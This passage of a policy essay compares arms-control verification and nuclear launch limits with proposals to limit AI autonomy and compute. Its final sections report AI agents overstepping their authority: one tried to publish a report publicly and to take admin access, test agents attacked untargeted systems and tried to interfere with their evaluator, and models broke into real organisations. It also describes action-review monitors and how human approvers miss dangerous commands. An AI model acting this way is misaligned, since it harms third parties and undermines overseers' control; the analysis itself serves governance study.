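The United States reached a much clearer verdict on another clause of the same treaty, which required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Soviets built one near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, and Reagan's directive called it a violation outright. Moscow later agreed to dismantle it. Photographs can show where a radar stands and which way it points. A ban on automation would be easier to check if its drafters also based it on something outsiders can measure,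 such as a minimum number of minutes or a particular piece of machinery.

### Checking that a person decided

Because a weapon's software is invisible, ICRAC proposes checking attacks afterwards. Armed forces would keep tamper-proof records of each engagement and release particular ones to a treaty organisation on request, to prove that a person was in the loop rather than only on the loop. The physicist Jürgen Altmann argues for similar checks on armed uncrewed vehicles in *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024). About 40 countries already have armed drones, so the scheme would have many engagements to record.

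An army can make its attack records tamper-evident by computing a short digital fingerprint from each one. It records what the operator saw, the command to attack and the time, then sends only the fingerprint to the treaty organisation and keeps the record secret. If the organisation later asks about an attack, the army hands over the record and the organisation recomputes the fingerprint to check that it matches. Changing a single character would produce a different fingerprint, so the organisation could tell if the army had rewritten the record after a strike went wrong.

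The fingerprint shows that nobody altered the record after sending it, but not that the record was true to begin with. A drone could choose its own target while a script filled in an operator's approval. The organisation also has to learn that an attack took place and who carried it out. Even an accurate record of a button press proves little about the operator's judgement, since the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 would have had one.

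In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose adding routine inspections of the places where armies develop, test, make and store remotely operated weapons. They also expect national intelligence to reveal any cheating large enough to threaten another country's security. This seems right for a new type of weapon that needs factories and test flights, but it is less convincing for an army that already has thousands of remotely piloted drones, which may need only new software to become autonomous.

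Logs are even less useful for checking nuclear weapons, because there might be no chance to review them after the first engagement. Inspectors would have to look at procedures, crews and exercises instead. They could check whether warning officers still staff their posts and whether the checklists still require their answers. They could also ask for a drill in which the officer playing the leader says nothing, and watch whether the process stops.

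Saltini and Pan write that even if every nuclear power pledged to keep launch decisions under human control, there would be no simple way to verify the pledges. A government would have good reasons to refuse to disclose exactly whose approval a launch requires, since anyone who knew could prevent a launch by killing those people.

People may be a better source of evidence than equipment. Removing a human step from a launch system would involve programmers, testers and the officers who lost their role, and some of them might talk. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report on how governments could check each other's AI projects, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to work and have strong precedent. However, the interviews about Perimeter came only after the Cold War, too late to affect anyone's decisions.

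A legislature can also inspect its own armed forces much more closely than a foreign inspector can. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, note that in the 1980s Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for the strategic missile defences that Reagan wanted to build. In April 2023 members of both parties introduced a bill to deny funding to any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. Congressional auditors can trace spending to check for violations of a funding ban, though such a ban would probably reassure Americans more than it would reassure Moscow or Beijing.

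### Checking a ceiling on accidents

Saltini and Pan propose capping the chance of accidental launch at one in 10 million each year, without specifying who must be in the loop. They think rules about particular safeguards are too hard to verify for software. To check whether a country stays below the cap, analysts would draw an *event tree*, which starts with a fault and branches at every safeguard that might stop it.

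Suppose that a warning system's software invents an attack twice a year. A second system fails to correct the error one time in 100, the officers on duty then miss it one time in 1,000, and leaders who receive a confirmed warning launch one time in ten. The yearly chance of an accidental launch by this route is

$$2 \times \frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{500{,}000}$$

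That is 20 times the ceiling, so the country would have to add a safeguard or take the software out.

The calculation would not convince a rival, who could not tell from outside whether the officers had come to trust the software. If they had, and missed one error in 20, the chance would be one in 10,000 a year. A country could not settle the matter from experience either, because it would need about 30 million years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million a year. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and those failures matter most here.

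### Checking chips and training runs

Checking a cap on AI capability can at least start with hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scher and Thiergart propose that governments locate the chips, exclude sites too small to matter, and verify that the remaining sites are not doing forbidden training.

They recommend tracking chips rather than hunting for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion adjustable values on machines spread over three continents. The model is small by current standards, but if the method works at scale, twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could do in about a month the training that would take one site 19 months, so even fairly small sites might need monitoring.

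Inspectors can track chips by counting them and installing cameras. Alternatively, each chip can report its own position. A server sends the chip a question and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip signs its answer with a secret key. Anyone who extracted that key could have a different machine answer from the approved location, which is why Scher and Thiergart think current chips need better protection against tampering.

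Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Under *compute accounting*, a data centre's owner keeps a register of the work done there and uses it to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. The forbidden run in the earlier example takes 69 million, or about 8%, so the owner has to account convincingly for more than 92% of the total.

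Inspectors would not have to repeat all of that work. If 8% of the register is false and they re-run randomly chosen, equally sized pieces of it, 37 pieces give them a 95% chance of hitting at least one false entry. With a million chips, the same run would be only 0.8% of the register, and they would need about 380 pieces. The obstacle is finding somewhere to do the re-runs, because the owner will not hand over its code and data and the inspectors will not trust the owner's computers. They would need a data centre that neither side could secretly control.

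Another method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly exchange corrections to its adjustable values. For a model with a trillion values at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, which would take 23 days over a link that carries one megabyte a second. Answering users' questions requires far less data, since 10,000 words or word fragments a second come to about 40 kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. Developers would try to get around this by compressing the exchanges. A thousandfold reduction would cut each one to 33 minutes, and the permitted speed would have to be lowered again.

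*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes limits of this kind. It would also let monitors observe data centres' power use, heat and network traffic from outside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably distinguish training from other work if a government was trying to disguise the training. The notes to the draft also mention the simpler approach of making sure that nobody has the chips.

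All of these methods measure computing power, which is only a stand-in for what a model can do. If better algorithms halved the computing needed every year, a limit would have to fall to an eighth of its level in three years to keep blocking the same model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that inspectors have no equivalent of the neutron measurement for a model. Researchers who study a model's inner workings cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

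### What works and what is still on paper

| Check | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Needs no new technology, but no AI treaty gives inspectors access |
| Locating chips by their reply times | Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025; its resistance to a government that owns the chips is unproven |
| Proving mathematically which model produced an output | Works in the laboratory for a fairly small model, very slowly |
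| Re-running a sample of declared work | A proposal; it needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Slow links between groups of chips | A proposal; Scher and Thiergart expect minor changes to existing equipment to be enough |
| A tamper-resistant guard processor beside each chip | A design; Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready in under two years |
| Sealed records of each attack | A proposal, using ordinary technology |
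| A ceiling on accidental launch | A proposal; the method comes from reactor safety |

Some of these ideas, such as the mathematical proof, are far from practical use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that one system took 803 seconds to prove a single use of Llama-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion adjustable values. The chip can run the model itself in about a second. The leading models are many times larger. The proof also covers only the use of a model, and proving that a company had not trained one would be a different and much bigger task.

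A legal right to inspect does not guarantee that inspections happen. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection of another member's territory, but as of 2021 no member had ever done so. Governments may worry that they would be embarrassed if they found nothing, or that they would be inspected next. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while belonging to it. Laboratories that make vaccines can look much like laboratories that make weapons, and data centres used for different purposes can also look alike.

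### Does human control need checking?

There is a reasonable argument that a limit on automating nuclear launch hardly needs verification, because each government wants the limit for its own reasons. An automatic trigger endangers the country that builds it and takes the most important decision away from its leaders. Marshal Akhromeev reportedly turned down the automatic version of Perimeter in secret, though no treaty or inspector required him to. Copying a rival's trigger would also bring little benefit, since it would not slow the rival's missiles or protect one's own. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, a country that falls behind has a reason to catch up.

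The argument depends on how much leaders fear an attack. Suppose a leader believes that an automatic trigger would halve the chance of a surprise attack but add a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accidental launch, and considers the two equally bad. If the leader thinks the chance of a surprise attack is one in 100,000 a year, the trigger removes a risk of one in 200,000 and adds one of one in 10,000, so the leader refuses it. If the leader thinks the chance is one in 1,000, the same trigger removes a risk of one in 2,000, five times the risk it adds, so the leader accepts it. The leader also has no reason to count the deaths that an accident would cause in other countries, so even a calm government would tolerate more risk than its neighbours would like.

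Depp and Scharre warn American officials not to assume that rivals will judge the risks as they do. They cite Perimeter and Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that could in principle patrol without a crew. Perimeter is a mixed example, because by most accounts the Soviets kept officers in it. Poseidon shows the difference more clearly. In 2016 the American general in charge of the bomber force said that a new bomber able to fly without a crew would always carry one when armed with nuclear weapons. Both governments wanted to avoid accidents, but they reached different conclusions about what was safe.

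In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues describe how fear of being left behind may push a government to automate more of its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning. Saltini and Pan likewise expect countries that feel weaker to accept more risk in return for faster decisions. Verification would be most useful to these governments, because their fears are based partly on guesses about the other side.

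Self-interest also affects only the choices that a leader knows about. Depp and Scharre worry about "creeping automation", in which each new filter or recommendation looks harmless and nobody decides to remove the human. Without an agreed definition of human control, a government could also believe it was keeping its promise while a rival concluded it was cheating.

In conventional war the incentive to keep human control can reverse, as the jamming of drones in Ukraine has shown. An army there gains from removing it and loses if only its enemy does so. Its opponents could observe only that its drones keep hitting their targets after the jammers are on. Even then, they might not be able to tell from the wreckage whether a person or the software had picked the target.

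## The historical record of autonomy limits and capability limits

Governments have kept some limits that nobody could verify and broken others that satellites were monitoring. The table compares ten limits on autonomy or capability on the same questions, along with aviation, where regulators gave the machine final authority.

| Case | Was the restricted thing feasible? | Who wanted it? | What did they write down? | How long did the limit last? | Did outsiders check? | Did anyone break it? |
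|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic nuclear launch, US (autonomy) | Partly: the sensors gave false alarms | Almost nobody before 2019 | Nothing until a 2022 pledge and a law for fiscal year 2025 | Since about 1959 | No | No sign of it |
| Automatic nuclear launch, USSR and Russia (autonomy) | Probably: engineers had a design | Engineers and a senior party official | Little that is public | Since the 1980s, if Russia still keeps it | No | Unknown |
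| Sea mines that stay live (autonomy) | Yes | Navies | A 1907 convention | In force from 1910, ignored from 1914 | No | Yes, though it did not formally apply |
| Antipersonnel landmines (autonomy, partly capability) | Yes, cheaply | Armies with long borders to defend | A 1997 treaty | Since 1999, but five members left in 2025–26 | Yearly reports | Yes: Ukraine suspended it in wartime |
| Autonomous weapons (autonomy) | Increasingly | Armies facing jammed radio links | National policies, no treaty | No binding limit yet | No | Nothing binding to break |
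| Final say over collision avoidance (autonomy, given up) | Yes | Regulators and airlines | A 2003 rule to obey the machine | People had the final say until 2003 | Accident investigators | Many pilots still disobey the machine |
| Missile defences (capability) | Partly | Supporters of missile defence | The 1972 ABM Treaty | 30 years | Satellites | Yes: a Soviet radar |
| Biological weapons (capability) | Yes | The Soviet military | A 1972 convention | Since 1975 | No | Yes, secretly and on a large scale |
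| Nuclear testing (capability) | Yes | Weapons laboratories | Treaties of 1963, 1974 and 1996 | Since 1963 for tests above ground | Seismic stations, air samples, satellites | Some underground tests leaked fallout abroad |
| Blinding lasers (capability) | Yes | Some armies | A 1995 protocol | Since 1998 | No | No confirmed case |
| Gene-splicing experiments (capability) | Yes | Biologists | A published letter | Seven months | Only colleagues | No known case |

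### Five limits on capability

The ABM Treaty lasted as long as both governments thought they gained from it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three motives for arms control (disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival) and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiations. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone, and President George W. Bush wanted defences against smaller arsenals such as the one North Korea might build. He gave the required six months' notice, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

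The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. Nixon had already given up the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers doubted its military value. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its own programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the real cause until 1992.

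The nuclear test ban of 1963 covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both countries then carried out hundreds of tests underground, so the ban reduced fallout much more than it slowed the design of new weapons. A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test between 1999 and 2023.

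In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was advertising such a weapon, and the Pentagon cancelled its own rifle-mounted laser at about the same time. But armies gave up little, since they could still use lasers to guide bombs, measure distances and blind an enemy's sensors.

The last case involved no governments at first. In a July 1974 letter, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974 genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023), the letter was a first in the history of science. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause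 with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The pause was unusually easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments and most of those relied on public money.

### When a limit needs no inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a theory of which limits governments can agree on. They model a country that has promised not to build a weapon and might cheat. Leaving out their discounting of the future, cheating does not pay if

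$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, $\tau$ is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded, $S$ is what the cheat loses when the deal collapses, $G$ is the gain from having the weapon and $k$ is the programme's cost.

Suppose $S$ is 10, $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $k$ is 1. If the weapon is worth 50, the deal holds only if the other side has at least a one in three chance of detecting a secret programme. If the weapon is worth 20, the deal holds even with no chance of detection. But if the weapon is worth 50 and a secret programme is twice as likely to succeed, the chance of detection must be nearly 90%.

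More inspection can make violations easier to detect, but it can also reveal things an enemy could use. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because the offices that had hidden its weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, but American officials took its obstruction as evidence of guilt.

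Many successful agreements covered things that a rival could see without being given access. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They failed to limit aircraft, partly because a factory making airliners could switch to making bombers.

The theory is about weapons, but the inequality also helps to explain limits on autonomy. If a leader thinks an automatic launch system would mainly add a risk of accidental war, $G$ is near zero or negative, and the leader has little reason to build one, even without inspectors. For an army whose drones keep losing their radio links, $G$ is large and $k$ may be only the cost of new software.

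### The argument that autonomy limits last

The longest-lasting autonomy limit, the human order required for a US nuclear launch, was not set by a treaty. As far as anyone knows, it has held for more than six decades, through the Cuban missile crisis and several false alarms. By most accounts the Soviet Union also kept people in the final step. Formal limits on weapons have been less durable. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned treaties, covering intermediate-range missiles, observation flights and conventional forces in Europe. Russia also suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures in 2023.

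The difference may come down to what states must give up. A government can keep a person in the launch decision without giving up any missiles, satellites or computers. In ChinaTalk's discussion, former White House official Chris McGuire said he could see the argument that banning fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems would be worth more than any strategic benefit they offered. Capability caps often require a larger sacrifice because, unlike a rule about who approves a launch, they also restrict peaceful uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a dilemma for states that want to curb military competition without losing valuable civilian technology.

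Because of self-interest, this limit also depends less on trust between rivals, since copying a rival's automatic trigger would not make a country safer. But a country that gave up missile defences or germ weapons might regret it if its rival cheated.

On this view, the lack of a written agreement is a sign of strength. Vaynman notes in *Enemies in Agreement* that states can restrain themselves informally, and avoid the cost of monitoring, when they expect each other's interests to be aligned. Even aviation fits the view that people kept the decisions they had good reason to keep, since regulators gave the machine priority where human judgement had contributed to fatal collisions.

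### The argument that nobody has tested them

A sceptic would reply that a limit proves very little if nobody wants to cross it. The American records contain no Cold War proposal to launch without a human order, and the story of the Soviet refusal rests largely on one engineer's account. McGuire's account of how the American pledge came about supports the sceptic. When he suggested in 2021 that the government rule out using AI for nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do that. He said the sentence "slipped into the review" almost because they had more important things to argue about.

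The limit also covers very little. McGuire thinks that once a nuclear war began, commanders would delegate decisions and AI might make some of them, perhaps including further nuclear strikes. His fellow guest Pranay Vaddi imagined a president approving one war plan, after which autonomous systems already in the region would find the targets. No American nuclear delivery system works that way now, but this arrangement would still include the human decision that everyone agrees on. Cold War predelegation already allowed launches without the president.

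Governments have been much worse at keeping limits on autonomy that got in the way of fighting. Navies ignored the sea-mine rules in 1914, Ukraine suspended its participation in the landmine treaty, and both armies in Ukraine have reasons to let drones finish an attack on their own. A US Naval War College article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, concludes that the sea-mine convention has never strictly applied in any war.

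The war with Iran has shown how little the convention now covers. *Iran is escalating the war by mining a key oil route* (Ronald, 2026) reported in March that Iran had begun laying a few dozen mines in the Strait of Hormuz. *Iran's Hormuz trap* (Hilotin, 2026) identified two types, both with sensors that detect passing ships. Both fall outside the convention, which was written for contact mines. The article also reported that Iran probably knew where each mine was and could guide approved ships past them. In July the US Navy's top officer said Iran was using mines to push traffic towards its own coast and collect tolls (Schuler, 2026, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*). A government can thus use a minefield for its own purposes even though each mine explodes without anyone's approval.

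The test ban is evidence against the view that autonomy limits, as a class, hold better than capability limits. It restricted a capability that both superpowers wanted, and they have kept to it above ground since 1963, apart from radioactive leaks from underground tests. Among the autonomy limits, only the one on nuclear launch decisions has a comparable record, and keeping it required much less sacrifice. The history therefore better supports the claim that governments keep limits of either kind when they give up little by doing so. Biological weapons are an exception even to this, because the United States thought they were easy to give up while the Soviet Union thought they were well worth having.

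### Small numbers and missing cases

We cannot tell from eleven cases which kind of limit lasts longer. If we count the two nuclear launch limits as kept and the two mine agreements as broken, and leave out autonomous weapons because they have no binding limit, two of four autonomy limits held. If we count the test ban, the laser ban and the gene-splicing pause as kept, three of five capability limits held. The 95% confidence intervals for the underlying success rates are 7–93% and 15–95%, which overlap almost completely. Even these intervals assume that the cases are independent, but the American and Soviet launch decisions came out of a single rivalry. A country that had secretly automated its launch system would also appear to have complied.

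A treaty's age can also be a misleading sign of compliance. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The biological weapons ban has been in force for half a century, but the Soviet Union violated it for about the first 17 years.

Relying on famous cases also distorts the record. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), published on Verfassungsblog, argues that people notice dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget technologies that nobody built. Maas estimates that governments considered or began 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Edward Teller's planned bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) adds human cloning,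 which countries have barely pursued despite having no explicit international agreement. If such cases count, restraint on capability is much more common than a list of treaties suggests.

A list of treaties also leaves out the failures, so it is weak evidence of how often attempts to set limits succeed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), researchers tend to treat that failure as a warning. Successes are rare, with Vaynman counting about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

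It is also hard to tell why a country held back. Maas warns that observers often assume an abandoned technology would never have worked, when politics or fear of the risks may have stopped it. Overlooking technical limits is just as easy. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the masculine image of petrol engines, but the batteries of the time also stored far less energy than a tank of petrol. Grace allows that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be very useful. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more study.

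AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that it has investigated: nuclear power, experiments to cool the climate, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Landmines and other weapons are among the possible cases it has not examined. Even the three investigated cases are uncertain, and the group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says the biggest doubt is whether the people who held back could have captured much of the value.

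Automatic nuclear launch would probably fail this test, because an accidental war would also destroy the country that caused it. Restraint about automatic launch is therefore weak evidence that governments will hold back when the danger falls mainly on other people.

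## Whether limits on AI autonomy can hold while capability grows

Leaders who refused an automatic launch system gave up little, because it would mostly have endangered their own countries. Companies that limit what an AI agent may do by itself, however, lose part of what their customers pay for. Researchers, governments and even some AI companies have still proposed limits on AI autonomy or capability.

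### Proposals to limit autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) sort AI systems into five levels by how much of a program the model controls. The table applies these levels to an imaginary assistant that handles a company's invoices.

| Level | What the model controls | The invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Summarises an invoice for a clerk |
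| Router | Which of several prepared paths to follow | Sends an invoice to the "pay" or "query" queue |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | Picks the payment tool and fills in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and when to stop | Works through a month's invoices |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program for moving money |

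Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop before the last level of autonomy. They argue that the risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people hand over more control. At the first four levels, developers decide what code the model can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. At the last level, the model writes its own code and may find a way around the block. Mitchell and colleagues cite the false alarm of June 1980 as a warning.

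This line is hard to apply to current products. Coding tools such as Claude Code routinely write and run new code, which puts them at the fifth level on a literal reading. But Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", so a developer could claim to comply by setting even loose constraints. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although they also say that agents become more useful as assistants with each level.

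Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, say a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals of its own, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only answer questions with probabilities. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If an agent tried to delete a database, the Scientist AI could estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

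Bengio and colleagues concede that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. They would use another copy of the system to screen out dangerous questions and answers, but say that laws and treaties are also necessary. In their view, a guard must be at least as capable as the agent it watches, so their method of limiting autonomy works only if the guard's capability grows along with the agent's.

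Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until someone can guarantee that they are secure. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot that only answers questions is general but passive, so both would face lighter rules. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even without proof of negligence. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

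Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a form of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery.

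Having a person on the loop satisfies most of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The article clearly requires a human decision only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act does not apply to military AI, and a general coding agent is not automatically high-risk.

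### Proposals to limit capability

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI vastly more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the statement's supporters ranged from Hinton, an AI pioneer, to Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

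The statement does not explain how a government would recognise superintelligence before someone had built it. Draft treaties avoid this problem by limiting computing power instead. Aguirre would back up his autonomy limit in the same way, allowing at most $10^{27}$ operations to train a model and $10^{20}$ operations a second to run it. The 100,000-chip site in the earlier example would need about 290 days to reach the training limit.

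Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace instead of a ban. In September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the improvement of AI models so that safety work can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

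- Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk also backed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue at the same speed while companies withheld new capabilities from the public. That would restrict access to new capabilities without slowing their development.

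The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, rejected the plan. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, reports that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. China had some reason to think so, because Amodei also wanted to keep restricting its access to advanced chips.

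Others, including Zvi Mowshowitz, think pacing is too weak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was itself racing towards superintelligence, and so encouraging its competitors to race too. He also doubted that careful engineering and moderate caution would be enough for much more capable systems.

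### One launch decision and thousands of permissions

Nuclear launch is a poor model for AI agents in several ways, starting with the number of decisions. No president has had to decide whether to launch on a warning of attack, while a coding agent may ask its user for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. If checking a request properly takes 30 seconds, 100 requests take 50 minutes. A person supervising ten such agents would need more than eight hours a day.

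Few people seem to check permission requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of them, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show that people were careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and the company compared the tester's response with that of the separate model that reviews Claude's actions in auto mode.

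| | Reviewing model blocked the command | Reviewing model allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the model caught 89%. Together they would have caught 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing. If the testers and the model had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the model missed, but they caught only six. The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

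Anthropic sells Claude Code and was defending a change it had already decided to make. The testers also had no real project to protect, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But real users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission requests switched off.

People pay more attention to larger questions. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject 39% of the plans. Some of them probably just want a different design, but they are at least reading the plan. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a similar pattern among experienced users, who approve fewer steps but interrupt the agent more often. Moving from approving each step (in the loop) to monitoring and intervening (on the loop) may have made them better supervisors.

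An automatic check also struggles with large numbers. If each action has a chance $q$ of causing serious harm and an agent takes $n$ independent actions, the chance of at least one serious harm is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose a guard allows every action with less than a one in 10,000 risk of serious harm. An agent that takes 10,000 actions just under that limit has a 63% chance of causing such harm at least once. A per-action limit that seems strict can therefore be far too loose for an agent that runs all day.

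### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent that meets an obstacle may try something nobody authorised, which a missile cannot do when the president refuses a launch. Anthropic gives two examples from its own offices. When Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public website. When an employee asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, it tried to use a role with full administrative control. A model reviewing its actions blocked both attempts.

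In July 2026 OpenAI's agents caused a much more serious incident. During a cybersecurity test, they attacked Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors worked when they wrote their paper. According to Outlook India, the agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although the agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

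In these cybersecurity tests, developers had asked the agents to attack something, so the results do not show how often an agent with an ordinary office task would do the same. They do show that telling an agent its limits does not enforce them. American officials faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in Europe, and added locks. Unlike a missile, however, an AI model may find gaps in a barrier that stopped its less capable predecessor.

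Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons for wanting to slow down. He warned that within six to 12 months, more powerful agents behaving this way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

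### What autonomy is worth

In ChinaTalk's discussion, former White House official Chris McGuire said that leaving the first nuclear decision to the president has little downside beyond "a very stressful few minutes". Automating it would save that time only in an event everyone hopes will never happen.

An AI agent's autonomy is useful every day. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it. Among its business customers, those who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although the most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt auto mode.

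The tasks are also getting longer. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In 2023, GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 3.5 minutes half the time. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, could do the same for tasks of at least 16 hours, and METR considers its current tests unreliable beyond that length. An agent that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work, but a person who had to approve every step of a two-day task would lose much of the benefit of delegating it.

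AI companies have an even stronger incentive in their own research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude still worked under human supervision, and the exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even so, a company that required a person to lead every project would give up a growing share of its output, while competitors without that rule would not.

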